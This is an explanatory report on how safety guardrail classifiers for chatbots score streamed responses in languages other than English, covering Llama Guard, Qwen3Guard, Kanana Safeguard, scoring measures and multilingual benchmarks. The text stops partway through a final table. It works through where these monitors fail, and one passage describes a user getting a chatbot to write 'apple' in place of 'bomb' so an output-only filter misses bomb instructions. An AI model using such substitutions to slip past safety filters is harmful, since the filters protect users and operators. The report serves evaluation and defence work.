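# How well safety guardrail models judge streamed text in languages other than English

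## What does a guardrail model do, and what changes when it reads a stream?

A guardrail model is a classifier that labels the text going into or coming out of a chatbot as safe or unsafe. It runs as a separate program. The company behind the service sends it the user's message, the chatbot's answer or both, and blocks any text the model labels unsafe. Most guardrail models are language models small enough to run on every exchange. Their developers have trained them further on examples of acceptable and unacceptable conversation.

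Developers add this second layer because the chatbot's own safety training sometimes fails. *Guard Vector* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Korean telecoms company KT, lists the known weaknesses of that training: new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), kinds of harm the training did not cover, and uneven behaviour across languages. Guardrails also behave unevenly across languages. Developers trained most of the well-known ones mainly on English and tested them on finished answers, but chatbots reply in many languages and display their words as they produce them.

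### Judging a question and judging an answer

Llama Guard, a model Meta published in December 2023, assesses the risk both in what a user asks and in what an AI system answers. A line in its instructions specifies whether to assess the user's messages or the chatbot's. These are different judgements because users mostly ask for things and chatbots mostly supply them. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) objected that the two risks were not separated by any of the automatic tools web companies already had for moderating posts and comments, which were the obvious ones to reuse for chatbots.

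*AI's self-protection system*, the Korean internet company Kakao's account of its own guardrails, illustrates the difference with a user who asks how to secretly take a friend's belongings. The question falls under "crime" however the chatbot responds. If the chatbot suggests slipping an item into a bag while the friend is away, the answer is unsafe. If it refuses, or replies that theft is illegal and betrays a trust, the answer is safe, even though the topic is the same and much of the vocabulary may be too.

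Kakao checks both the user's prompt and the chatbot's answer because a user can get the chatbot to write "apple" wherever it means "bomb", and a filter that sees only the answer may then miss instructions for making a bomb. The prompt arrives whole, so streaming is a problem only for the answer. Lee and colleagues therefore test their guardrails only on answers.

### Four models and their policies

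Four guardrail models appear often in research on this subject. Meta released Llama Guard 3 in July 2024. It has eight billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) and supports English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai, according to the copy of Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* card in Microsoft's Azure catalogue. Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, adds images and supports the same languages, according to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* card. ShieldGemma, which Google released in 2024, builds on the Gemma 2 language model and defines its task in English, according to Lee and colleagues. ShieldGemma 2, released in 2025, classifies images. Kanana Safeguard is an eight-billion-parameter model that Kakao (2025) trained on data made to reflect Korean language and culture and released in May 2025. Qwen3Guard, released in September 2025, has a Gen version for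 finished text and a Stream version for text as it arrives. Alibaba's Qwen Team claims in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) that it supports 119 languages and dialects.

Meta does not list Korean among the languages Llama Guard 3 supports, so a Korean test measures how the model performs outside its stated support. The Qwen Team claims support for 119 languages, but its training data is concentrated in far fewer. Chinese and English make up nearly half of the Gen version's training examples and Korean just under a tenth, while all the languages outside the thirteen largest together make up less than 6%.

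Each developer also writes a safety policy that defines what counts as unsafe. The policy from Inan and colleagues lists risk categories and, for each, gives guidelines on which text is acceptable and which is not. Llama Guard receives this policy as input along with the conversation, so an operator can replace it with a different one. To make the model follow whichever policy it receives, Inan and colleagues took some training examples, deleted the violated category from the policy text and changed the label to "safe".

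Developers define different risk categories for their guardrails. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* card lists fourteen, including specialised medical, legal and financial advice. Kakao's Kanana Safeguard has seven, and a sister model that focuses on prompts covers such advice instead. KT's policy has eleven and treats a chatbot's claim to have emotions or consciousness as a risk, for which Meta has no category. Kakao warns that a "safe" label from its models means only that the text falls outside the categories it has defined.

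A guardrail can lose points on someone else's test because the test follows a different policy, even when the guardrail has interpreted the text correctly. To address this, the Qwen Team added a third label, "controversial", which an operator can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

### How a language model returns a verdict

A language model takes in text and computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The simplest way to get a verdict from it is to have it generate one. Llama Guard 3 generates the word "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the text is unsafe, the codes of the violated categories. Other software parses that output. This method is easy to inspect but somewhat slow, because the model generates one token at a time.

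A quicker method skips the writing and compares the scores of two label tokens. Lee and colleagues add one token for "safe" and one for "unsafe" to the model's vocabulary and turn their raw scores, s and u, into a probability:

p(unsafe) = eᵘ / (eˢ + eᵘ)

If s = 0.5 and u = 1.5, for example, the probability of "unsafe" is 0.73. The guardrail flags the text if this probability reaches a threshold. Lee and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5; at 0.8, the same text would pass. They scored ShieldGemma in the same way, using its "Yes" and "No" tokens. Meta offers a similar option for Llama Guard 3, using the probability of the first output token as the "unsafe" score. Kanana Safeguard also needs to generate only one token, because Kakao trained it to put the whole verdict, including the category, in that token.

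Qwen3Guard-Stream uses a classification head, a small set of extra layers on top of the language model, instead of generating label tokens. At every token of the response, the head converts the model's internal state into probabilities for safe, controversial and unsafe, without reprocessing earlier tokens. When the Qwen Team simulated streaming with the Gen version, they had to resubmit the whole accumulated response after every 32 new tokens, and its computing time exceeded the Stream version's by a growing margin as responses got longer.

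### From the finished answer to the growing one

In full-text evaluation, which papers also call "offline", the guardrail judges the finished response once. Guardrails are still usually described this way. For example, *ProbGuard* (August 2026) describes existing guardrails as assigning one label to a completed response. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) explains the drawbacks for a live service. If the service displays the answer at once and withdraws it after a bad verdict, the user has already read the harmful text. If it holds the answer until the verdict arrives, every user waits, including the great majority whose answers are harmless.

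In streaming evaluation, the guardrail judges the response repeatedly as it grows. Each judgement covers a prefix, which is all the text so far. Some operators do this with guardrails trained only on complete texts, treating each prefix as a whole answer. Li and colleagues object that such a model performs better the more of the response it has, so it tends to stop harmful text late. It can also make the opposite mistake and stop harmless text, as an invented case shows.

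Suppose a user asks what to do about a neighbour's barking dog and the chatbot's answer runs to 250 characters. The service checks the answer every 100 characters and once more at the end, following the schedule of Lee and colleagues, and uses a threshold of 0.5. The first 100 characters offer sympathy and suggest talking to the neighbour. The guardrail returns a 0.03 probability that the text is unsafe, and the answer continues. The next 100 characters recommend poisoning the dog's food. The guardrail now judges all 200 characters, including the harmless opening, and returns 0.91. Under the first-trigger rule, a response counts as unsafe as soon as the guardrail judges one of its prefixes unsafe, so the check at 250 never takes place. If the service was displaying text immediately, the user has already read the advice.

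In another example, an answer of the same length mentions that some people poison barking dogs, adds that this is cruel and a crime, and recommends mediation. The guardrail scores it 0.05 at 100 characters. At 200 characters, the text includes the mention of poison but not the condemnation, and the score rises to 0.58. The complete text would score 0.06. Full-text evaluation therefore passes the answer, but streaming evaluation flags it, and under the first-trigger rule the last 50 characters cannot reverse the flag.

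The last prefix a guardrail judges in a stream is the complete response. A guardrail that always gives the same verdict on the same text will therefore flag every response in streaming that it flags in full-text evaluation, and possibly others. Those others may be harmful responses that it would otherwise have missed or harmless ones, and much of the research on streaming guardrails is about the proportion of each.

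The number of checks also depends on the length of the answer, and each check can raise a correct or a false alarm. Kor Ethical QA, a public Korean test set of answers to sensitive questions, yields 49,692 prefixes from 29,146 answers on the 100-character schedule, or about 1.7 checks per answer. The harmful responses in Li and colleagues' dataset average about 416 words, so each would get about 25 checks, assuming six characters for an English word and its space.

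### Where the checks fall

A service can run a check after every token, after a fixed amount of new text, or at the end of each sentence. Lee and colleagues chose a fixed number of characters because a chatbot and its guardrail may split the same text into different tokens, but they count characters the same way. Checking at sentence ends would often avoid cuts like the one in the second dog answer, but the wait for each check would vary with the length of the sentence.

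Qwen3Guard-Stream and the monitor built by Li and colleagues both check every token. With so many checks, stopping at the first flagged token would cause frequent false alarms, and neither system does this. Qwen3Guard-Stream flags a response only when two consecutive tokens are classified as unsafe or controversial. Li and colleagues' monitor counts harmful tokens and stops the output when the count reaches a limit set by the operator. Scores from these systems and from the Korean tests therefore reflect different stopping rules as well as different guardrails.

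Researchers also disagree about whether a verdict on a prefix should judge the text so far or predict what follows. When the Qwen Team labelled training data for the Stream version, they had a second model confirm that each flagged prefix was already unsafe, without predicting the rest. *ProbGuard* instead defines risk as the probability that the continuation will be unsafe. In the first dog answer, a good forecaster might have flagged the text at 100 characters, before any harmful word appeared, but a guardrail that judges only the text so far would have been wrong to do so.

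### Another language and unfinished text, apart and together

Tests on complete texts in several languages show how much a guardrail model's performance drops when the language changes, and tests on streamed English show how much it drops when the model reads fragments. When the model reads streamed text in another language, the drop may be larger than the sum of the two. This could plausibly happen in Korean, where the verb and often the negation come at the end of the sentence, so a cut in the middle can remove the words that distinguish recommending an act from condemning it.

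The Qwen Team's reported scores for the two versions of their model allow a rough check. The figures below are F1 scores out of 100 on a multilingual set of chatbot responses, judged in strict mode. F1 rises as a guardrail catches more harmful responses with fewer false alarms.

| Model size (parameters) | English, Gen | English, Stream | Korean, Gen | Korean, Stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 75.7 | 76.1 | 75.2 | 69.5 |
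| 4 billion | 79.3 | 76.1 | 76.0 | 72.9 |
| 8 billion | 78.4 | 76.6 | 77.8 | 74.5 |

The smallest model does about as well in Korean as in English on complete texts, and about as well on streamed English as on complete English, but it loses nearly six points on streamed Korean. Testing only complete Korean and streamed English would miss this drop. The 4-billion-parameter model has no extra loss in Korean, losing about three points in either language when the text is streamed, and the largest model falls between the two.

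This evidence is only suggestive, because Gen and Stream are built differently and also have different amounts of text when they judge. A better test would run one guardrail on the same responses twice, once whole and once in prefixes, in both English and the other language. Lee and colleagues made the whole-versus-prefix comparison for Korean, but they report no English results and tested Chinese and Japanese only on complete texts.

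## How is a guardrail scored on streamed text?

A guardrail gives several verdicts on a streamed response, but the first-trigger rule reduces them to one, so the standard measures for classifiers apply to streams as they do to complete texts. They show how often the guardrail stops the right responses. Developers need a separate measure for how soon it stops them, and they do not yet agree on one.

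### From verdicts to error rates

Every scored response falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is an unsafe response that the guardrail flags, and a false negative (FN) is an unsafe response that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a safe response that the guardrail flags, and a true negative (TN) is a safe response that it lets through.

Lee and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on streamed answers from Kor Ethical QA, which has 14,573 safe and 14,573 unsafe answers. It missed 22.47% of the unsafe answers (about 3,275) and caught the other 11,298. It wrongly flagged 1.84% of the safe answers (about 268) and let the other 14,305 through. The other scores are calculated from these counts.

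| Measure | Formula | Llama Guard 3, streamed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 11,298 / 14,573 | 77.53% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (TP + FN) | 3,275 / 14,573 | 22.47% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 268 / 14,573 | 1.84% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 11,298 / 11,566 | 97.68% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 2 × 97.68 × 77.53 / 175.21 | 86.45 |
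| Balanced error rate (BER) | (FPR + FNR) / 2 | (1.84 + 22.47) / 2 | 12.16 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would be. BER is an error rate, so lower is better. A guardrail that flags at random has a BER of 50 regardless of how often it flags.

Lee and colleagues call their score "binary micro-F1", but the 86.45 they report for Llama Guard 3 is the ordinary F1 of the unsafe class. Micro-averaging pools the counts for both classes before computing F1. When every response has exactly one of two labels, the result equals accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, which would be 87.84 for Llama Guard 3.

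Other papers use "F1" for a different measure. *From Judgment to Interference* scores its token-by-token monitor with macro F1, which is the average of one F1 computed with "unsafe" as the positive class and another with "safe". On the Korean counts above, macro F1 would be 87.7. The three versions of F1 give similar scores here because Llama Guard 3 does fairly well on both classes, but they differ widely for a guardrail that makes mostly one kind of error.

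Some test sets contain only safe responses. F1 and BER are uninformative on these sets, so researchers report accuracy instead, which is TN / (TN + FP), or 1 − FPR. The all-safe set from Lee and colleagues has 108 harmless Korean answers whose wording might set off a guardrail. (One of their training examples of this kind explains how to gut a fish.) Llama Guard 3's streamed accuracy on the set was 88.9%, so it wrongly flagged 12 answers. With so few answers, the true FPR could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 18%, but even 6% is well above the same guardrail's 1.84% on Kor Ethical QA with the same checking interval. FPR depends heavily on which safe answers the testers chose.

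To measure the effect of streaming itself, Lee and colleagues subtract the full-text F1 from the streaming F1. A difference near zero looks like no change, and that reading can be wrong. Streaming adds flags and takes none away, so FNR can only fall and FPR can only rise. The difference in F1 nets one against the other. On a set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe responses,

F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall + FPR)

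and it follows that streaming raises F1 when the gain in recall is more than recall / (1 + FPR) times the rise in FPR, with both taken from the full-text test. For a good guardrail that factor is a little under one, so F1 trades a point of recall for roughly a point of FPR. One of KT's own guardrails lost only 0.08 points of F1 on Kor Ethical QA when Lee and colleagues streamed the answers. Meanwhile its FPR rose from 0.37% to 4.72%, or from about 54 false alarms to 688, and its FNR fell from 9.56% to 5.78%. An operator would certainly notice that change.

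### The score for flagging everything

On a balanced set, an F1 in the sixties is no evidence that a guardrail can tell safe responses from unsafe ones. A guardrail that flags every response has 100% recall and 50% precision, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 66.7%. Its BER is 50%, no better than random guessing.

Kanana Safeguard's streamed F1 on Kor Ethical QA is 73.94, not far above the 66.7 that a guardrail would get by flagging every answer. Kanana missed only 0.47% of the unsafe answers, but it flagged 69.69% of the safe ones, more than 10,000 answers. Its BER of 35.08 shows this problem much more clearly than its F1 does. Even an F1 of 80 can be poor, because by the formula above, a guardrail that catches every unsafe answer and flags half of the safe ones scores exactly 80.

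A guardrail that flags every response has an F1 score of 2π / (1 + π), where π is the share of responses that are unsafe. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, applied the first-trigger rule at every token and tested several guardrails on answers to questions that combine text with images. Three streaming guardrails from other developers had F1 scores of 0.7097, 0.7097 and 0.7096 on one set of questions, and 0.7461, 0.7461 and 0.7460 on another. Separate models are unlikely to score this closely unless they make the same decision on almost every response. They probably flag nearly everything, which would produce these scores if about 55% of the responses in the first set and 60% in the second were unsafe. The new guardrail that Li, Wu and colleagues propose scored 0.80 on both sets, which is a real improvement but only six to nine points above the apparent score for flagging everything.

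### When unsafe answers are rare

Balanced test sets are convenient, but live traffic is nothing like them. Lee and colleagues note that most of the answers a deployed guardrail sees are safe, because the chatbot's own safety training prevents most of the others. Precision falls as unsafe answers become rarer, even if the guardrail behaves exactly as before:

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR)

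Lee and colleagues do not publish precision for a realistic mix of safe and unsafe answers, but it can be estimated from their error rates. If 1% of answers are unsafe, a set of 10,000 would contain 100 unsafe answers and 9,900 safe ones. Llama Guard 3 would catch 78 of the unsafe answers and wrongly flag 182 safe ones, so about 30% of its flags would be correct. Kanana Safeguard would catch nearly all of the 100 and wrongly flag about 6,900, for a precision of about 1.4%, compared with 1% for flagging answers at random.

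In the table below, the error rates, F1 and BER for the two guardrails come from Lee and colleagues. The macro F1 scores, the precision at 1% and the whole bottom row were calculated for this report.

| Guardrail (Kor Ethical QA, streamed) | FNR | FPR | F1 | Macro F1 | BER | Precision if 1% of answers are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 22.47% | 1.84% | 86.45 | 87.7 | 12.16 | 30% |
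| Kanana Safeguard | 0.47% | 69.69% | 73.94 | 60.1 | 35.08 | 1.4% |
| Flags everything | 0% | 100% | 66.7 | 33.3 | 50 | 1% |

These figures assume that 1% of answers are unsafe and that everyday answers trigger a guardrail as often as the safe answers in Kor Ethical QA do. Everyday answers probably trigger it less often, because every question in that set touches on a sensitive subject, while many real users want a recipe or help with a spreadsheet. Precision in service may therefore be higher than these figures. Still, if 1% of answers are unsafe, Llama Guard 3 would need an FPR below about 0.8% for most of its flags to be correct, and F1 on a balanced test set does not show this.

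FPR, FNR and BER do not depend on how common unsafe answers are, which is a good reason to report them alongside F1. Guardrails can also be compared at a fixed false-alarm limit. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) does this for streaming guardrails at limits of 5% and 1%, so that none can gain recall simply by flagging more.

### Time to detect

None of these scores measures how early the guardrail intervenes. *ADTGuard* (2026) points out this limitation in its own results for streaming F1, which gives full credit for a flag on the last word.

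Lee and colleagues therefore add time to detect (TTD):

TTD = length of the prefix at the first flag / length of the complete response

In the barking-dog example, the guardrail flagged a 250-character answer at 200 characters, so the TTD was 80%. Lee and colleagues average this over the unsafe responses that the guardrail flags. The mean for Llama Guard 3 on Kor Ethical QA is 58.6%, so when it flags a harmful answer, on average more than half of the answer has already been generated.

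The mean leaves out every unsafe response that the guardrail misses, which can reverse a ranking. Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of Llama Guard 3 on prefixes, and its TTD is 62.7%, apparently slower than the original's 58.6%. But the fine-tuned version misses only 9.79% of unsafe responses, while the original misses 22.47%. If a missed response counts as 100%, since the user can read all of it, the averages become 67.9% for the original and 66.4% for the fine-tuned version, making the fine-tuned version faster. Perhaps it catches responses whose harm appears late, which the original never flags, and these raise its mean.

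A guardrail can also improve its TTD by flagging too readily, because TTD is measured only on unsafe answers, so false alarms don't affect it. Lee and colleagues report their lowest TTD on Kor Ethical QA, 48.8%, for a guardrail that they trained only on complete texts, but it also flags 79.5% of the safe answers.

Even when a response is unsafe, a guardrail may flag it early only by luck. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) tests for this with 332 matched pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, but one becomes harmful partway through and the other stays safe. The guardrail should flag only the first. Before its developers corrected its timing, it did so in 13.9% of pairs, flagged both responses in 45.8% and flagged neither in 40.4%. Its median first flag on the unsafe responses came 40 tokens before the harm began. Under TTD, flagging this early would improve the guardrail's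 score.

When a guardrail flags a response before any harmful text exists, it seems to be reacting in large part to the user's prompt. In one intermediate version of HaloGuard, 37.4% of the false alarms came within the first three tokens of the response. At the first token, the average score was 0.59 for safe responses that it wrongly flagged and 0.24 for other safe responses. One token of response cannot account for that gap, so the guardrail must have been reacting to the prompt.

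The paired test suits guardrails that judge only the text so far, so developers of forecasting guardrails could fairly object to it. But TTD doesn't distinguish good forecasting from flagging text too readily either.

The checking interval also sets a lower limit on TTD. A guardrail that checks every 100 characters cannot flag anything before character 100, so the lowest possible TTD is 100 divided by the response length. That is 10% for a 1,000-character answer and 80% for a 125-character one. An answer of 100 characters or fewer is checked only once, at the end, so its TTD can only be 100%. Kor Ethical QA averages about 1.7 checks per answer, so at least 29% of its answers get just one. The hair-trigger guardrail's 48.8% is probably close to the lowest possible score on this dataset at this interval.

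Comparing figures measured on different texts and checking schedules reveals very little about which guardrail is quicker. Li and colleagues report that their monitor stops a harmful response after an average of 18% of the text, about a third of the figure for Llama Guard 3 in Korean. But their monitor checks every token, and the harmful responses in their dataset run to hundreds of words, so its lowest possible figure is close to zero.

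### Measuring from where the harm begins

A fairer test would measure a guardrail's delay from the point where the response first becomes harmful. Someone has to mark that point, but ordinary datasets label only the complete response. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) argues that such labels cannot show whether a guardrail stays silent through a harmless opening, recognises when harm begins or reacts to it quickly.

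The Qwen Team built a public test set called Qwen3GuardTest, which other developers have since reused. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the team sampled responses from public safety datasets and its own collection, split them into sentences, and had human annotators pick the earliest sentence in which the content becomes unsafe or controversial. The team marked sentences because annotators rarely agree on an exact token. It discarded responses with inconsistent annotations and kept 813 ordinary responses, plus 569 that include the chatbot's reasoning before its answer. Discarding disputed cases probably made the test easier, since annotators are most likely to disagree about harm that builds up gradually.

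The team scores ordinary responses by exact hit rate, the share of responses in which the guardrail's first flagged token falls inside the marked sentence. Qwen3Guard-Stream reaches nearly 86%. A flag before or after the sentence counts as a miss, so flagging early gives no advantage. For the responses with reasoning, which are long and untidy, the team uses a looser measure, detection within the first 128 tokens, which occurs in about 66.8% of cases.

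In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) introduce a forecasting guardrail called StreamGuard and use the same 813 responses with a different scoring rule. They count a flag as on time if it comes at or before the end of the marked sentence, and as late if it comes after. Responses that are never flagged count as misses and stay in the total. The end of the sentence is a sensible deadline because harmful sentences often open with neutral words. But a flag counts as on time however early it comes, so a guardrail that flagged every response immediately would score 100%.

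All 813 responses are unsafe, so precision is always 100% and F1 adds no information beyond recall. Kavumba and colleagues therefore check false alarms on a second set, XSTest-Resp, whose safe answers share much of their vocabulary with unsafe requests. This check is necessary because a change that improves the on-time rate can also increase false alarms. They normally train StreamGuard on the average predicted harm across several possible continuations. Training it on the worst continuation instead raised its on-time rate from 92.6% to 95.1%, but also raised its FPR on the safe answers from 4.5% to 6.8%.

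Qwen3GuardTest has a more basic problem as a test of timing. Kavumba and colleagues found that the marked sentence comes first in 91% of the 813 responses. The set therefore mostly tests whether a guardrail reacts to an answer that is harmful from the start, and it has few cases like the first barking-dog answer.

SingStreamBench, the test set in the *SingProbe Technical Report*, deliberately includes such cases. Some of its responses begin with a long safe passage, to test whether background information or a disclaimer delays detection. However, its onset labels are open to dispute. SingProbe, the guardrail from the same developers, beats Qwen3Guard-Stream on SingStreamBench but clearly loses to it on Qwen3GuardTest. *Run One, Get Two* reports both results and notes that the same language model labelled the onsets in SingStreamBench and in SingProbe's training data. SingProbe's developers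 say the benchmark was manually verified, which should reduce this problem, but a guardrail may still do better on labels that resemble those it was trained on.

To mark individual tokens, Li and colleagues had a language model pick out the harmful sentences in a response, then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in them as harmful and the function words as harmless. A monitor can be trained on these labels, but they don't identify the point at which a reader would call the text dangerous.

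Their timing results therefore show how far into the response the monitor stops it, not how soon after the harm starts. The monitor stops about half of harmful responses within the first 10% of tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. Part of this speed may come from the prompt, which the monitor also reads. In their dataset, about 68% of responses to harmful prompts are harmful, compared with under 2% of responses to harmless prompts, so the monitor can make a good guess before much of the response has been generated.

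*NExT-Guard* (2026) offers some direct evidence of premature stopping. Human annotators marked the first explicitly harmful token in 300 responses, and the developers compared these positions with the points at which three guardrails intervened. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream and the largest monitor from Li and colleagues tended to stop before the marked token, often near the beginning of the response. The developers' own guardrail followed the human marks closely. The size of this difference may not carry over to messier text, because the developers chose responses in which the harm was easy to locate and had a product to promote. Still, the early stopping fits what the HaloGuard developers found in their own model.

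### Which scores can cross a language border?

FPR, FNR and BER can be compared between languages if the responses are translations of one another and the labels follow the same policy. Comparing F1 also requires the same share of unsafe responses in each set. Otherwise, an F1 gap of several points between English and Korean may come entirely from the difference in that share.

TTD is hard to compare across languages. Each Korean character represents a whole syllable, so a Korean answer usually has fewer characters than its English translation. If a 300-character English answer takes 150 characters in Korean, checking every 100 characters makes the lowest possible TTD 33% in English and 67% in Korean. The guardrail would look slower in Korean even if it needed no more of the answer to detect harm.

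Counting the delay in tokens creates a similar problem, because a tokenizer may need more tokens for a sentence in one language than in another. The delay also depends on the guardrail's stopping rule as well as its speed. *Run One, Get Two* reports a median delay of 5 tokens for its own method and 7 for Qwen3Guard-Stream, but acknowledges that the rules may explain part of the gap, because Qwen3Guard-Stream stops only after two unsafe tokens in a row, while the new method stops after one. Even within one language, Kavumba and colleagues had to compare models with different tokenizers on a common sequence of text prefixes, skipping any prefix that did not decode into valid text. Invalid prefixes are more likely in Korean than in English, because a token can end partway through a character, and standard text encoding uses three bytes for a Korean syllable but one for an English letter.

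Sentences are a better unit because a translation usually keeps roughly the same number of them. *SentGuard* (2026) reports Detection@K, the share of all unsafe responses that a guardrail flags within the first K sentences. The total includes responses the guardrail misses. Early flags still improve the score, so Detection@K needs a streaming false positive rate (FPR) alongside it, which *SentGuard* also reports.

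The on-time rate from Kavumba and colleagues is probably the best measure for comparing languages, again reported with an FPR. Translators could carry the marked sentence into each language, and a deadline at the end of the sentence suits Korean word order. The guardrails would have to run checks at the end of each sentence or more often, because checks every 100 characters can skip over a short sentence and make a good guardrail late. Lee and colleagues give only TTD as a timing measure for Korean. Their timing figures can help rank guardrails within their own tests, alongside misses and false alarms, but should not be compared with timing figures for English.

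## How much accuracy do guardrails lose on complete texts in other languages?

Most multilingual tests of guardrails use machine translations of an English test set with the original labels. Every language therefore has the same share of unsafe texts, which makes F1 scores comparable. If the translation preserves the harm, the difference between a guardrail's English score and its score in another language is due to language alone. Published losses range from almost nothing to more than 70 points of F1, and the largest are for guardrails trained on English.

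### The 2024 benchmark

*Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (Yang, Roth and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad comparison. The researchers tested four guardrails on seven sets of user prompts, with no chatbot responses. They used Google Translate to translate three English-only sets into Chinese, German, Russian, Arabic, Korean, Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili. The other four sets were already multilingual. The table gives F1 scores for three of the seven sets. Aegis-Defensive is the original Llama Guard further trained on the Aegis data, and MD-Judge is built on the Mistral 7B language model.

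| Guardrail | Aegis, English | Aegis, other languages | RTP-LX, English | RTP-LX, other languages | XSafety, English | XSafety, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Defensive | 85.0 | 79.0 | 86.9 | 86.6 | 67.6 | 73.1 |
| MD-Judge | 84.6 | 35.3 | 92.1 | 43.1 | 58.6 | 28.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 59.8 | 55.9 | 40.3 | 35.8 | 35.8 | 32.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 68.8 | 63.7 | 49.4 | 45.3 | 42.7 | 39.4 |

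Across the five sets in the main comparison, scores were lower in other languages than in English in 19 of 20 cases. Models that scored well in English could still lose many points, as MD-Judge did on RTP-LX, where it had the best English score and lost 49 points. Llama Guard 3 lost three to five points on every set, but its English scores were much lower.

Yang and colleagues also grouped the languages by how much text each has on the web. Aegis-Defensive's F1 on the Aegis prompts was 85.0 in English, 82.6 in the group with the most text (Chinese, German and Russian), 77.9 in the middle group (Arabic, Korean and Indonesian) and 66.7 in the group with the least (Bengali and Swahili). On ToxicChat, a set of real user queries, its F1 was 63.8 in English and 23.1 in the Bengali and Swahili group.

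Some of the low scores arise because a guardrail's policy differs from the benchmark's. When Yang and colleagues replaced Llama Guard 3's own policy with one written for RTP-LX, its F1 rose from 49.4 to 60.2 in English but only from 45.3 to 50.2 in other languages, so the gap grew from about four points to ten. The same change narrowed Llama Guard 2's gap from about 4.5 points to 1.5. A small gap measured under a policy that doesn't match the benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a guardrail works well in other languages.

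### The same prompts and answers in English and Japanese

*WildGuardTestJP*, a March 2026 paper by Kavumba, Bertolissi and colleagues that is separate from the one on StreamGuard, made a cleaner comparison possible by providing a Japanese version of WildGuardTest. The English original has 1,725 pairs of prompts and responses, including jailbreaks, and comes from the developers of WildGuard, an English-centred guardrail released in 2024.

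Language models with safety training often refuse to translate harmful text, so the researchers used a translation model that did not refuse. It translated each item, criticised its own draft and revised it. A second model graded the results and rejected 71 prompts and 111 responses. Other models retranslated these, but the researchers kept the first translation in eleven cases where no alternative was good enough.

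The Japanese scores below come from Kavumba and colleagues, who give none for English. The English scores come from the earlier *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, in which the Qwen Team tested many of the same guardrails on the English original. All scores are F1.

| Guardrail | Prompts, English | Prompts, Japanese | Responses, English | Responses, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 88.9 | 77.3 | 75.4 | 67.1 |
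| Llama Guard 3 | 76.4 | 67.1 | 69.5 | 64.3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 54.2 | 46.2 | 49.9 | 42.4 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 88.1 | 88.5 | 77.9 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict | 88.9 | 87.9 | 78.9 | 77.1 |

The three English-centred guardrails lose 8 to 12 points on prompts and 5 to 8 on responses, while the two multilingual ones lose at most three. Two teams ran these tests, so differences in set-up could account for a point or so, but they are unlikely to explain WildGuard's 12-point loss.

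WildGuard's loss seems to come from a lack of Japanese training examples, because training on such examples largely removed it. Kavumba and colleagues translated WildGuard's training data into Japanese and trained a Japanese model on it. The model scored 88.2 on Japanese prompts and 78.3 on responses, about as good as WildGuard in English. The comparison slightly favors the new model because the same pipeline produced its training data and the test.

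### From seventeen languages to 132

PolyGuard is a family of guardrails and a collection of data. According to *PolyGuard* (2025), its training set has 1.91 million exchanges in 17 languages, and its test set has 29,000 samples. The Qwen Team used the responses from that test set to compare several guardrails. The F1 scores below cover some of the languages, and the last column is the average for eight languages that the team did not list separately.

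| Guardrail | English | French | Russian | Japanese | Korean | Arabic | Eight others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.7 | 67.1 | 69.2 | 65.8 | 64.0 | 62.6 | 65.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.4 | 55.4 | 55.5 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 46.8 | 52.2 |
| WildGuard | 74.5 | 71.8 | 71.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 44.4 | 58.8 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 77.7 | 72.8 | 70.4 | 72.6 | 73.6 | 77.2 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict | 78.4 | 76.8 | 78.2 | 76.9 | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.0 |

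Meta's list of supported languages predicts these results poorly. Llama Guard 3 does better in Russian, which is not on the list, than in French, which is. Llama Guard 4 is newer and supports the same languages, yet it loses 11 points in French and over 14 in Korean. WildGuard loses 3 points in French and 30 in Arabic, so a single figure for "non-English" would be misleading.

The losses on RTP-LX are much larger. The Qwen Team tested these prompts in 40 languages. WildGuard's F1 fell from 93.9 in English to 52.9 in Korean, 17.3 in Arabic and an average of 37.5 across the thirty languages not listed separately. Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B in strict mode scored 92.1, 86.2, 88.4 and 83.9, respectively. Llama Guard 3 scored 50.0 in English and 46.6 on average, very close to what Yang and colleagues had measured a year earlier.

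*AprielGuard* (2025) describes a multilingual test that ServiceNow, an American software company, made for a guardrail with eight billion parameters. The developers translated their English test sets of prompts and conversations into French, Canadian French, German, Dutch, Spanish, Italian, Brazilian Portuguese and Japanese. The guardrail's F1 stayed close to its English level in all of them except Japanese, where it dropped slightly. The result is encouraging for western European languages but is limited evidence about Korean or Arabic, because Japanese, the only non-European language tested, was also the only one to show a loss.

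*X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) covers far more languages, with much worse results. Upadhayay and Behzadan took 500 responses from a language model without safety training and translated them into 132 languages with Google's translation service. They then compared their guardrail, which first translates its input into English, with Llama Guard 3 in the languages Meta supports. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

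| Language | Llama Guard 3 | X-Guard |
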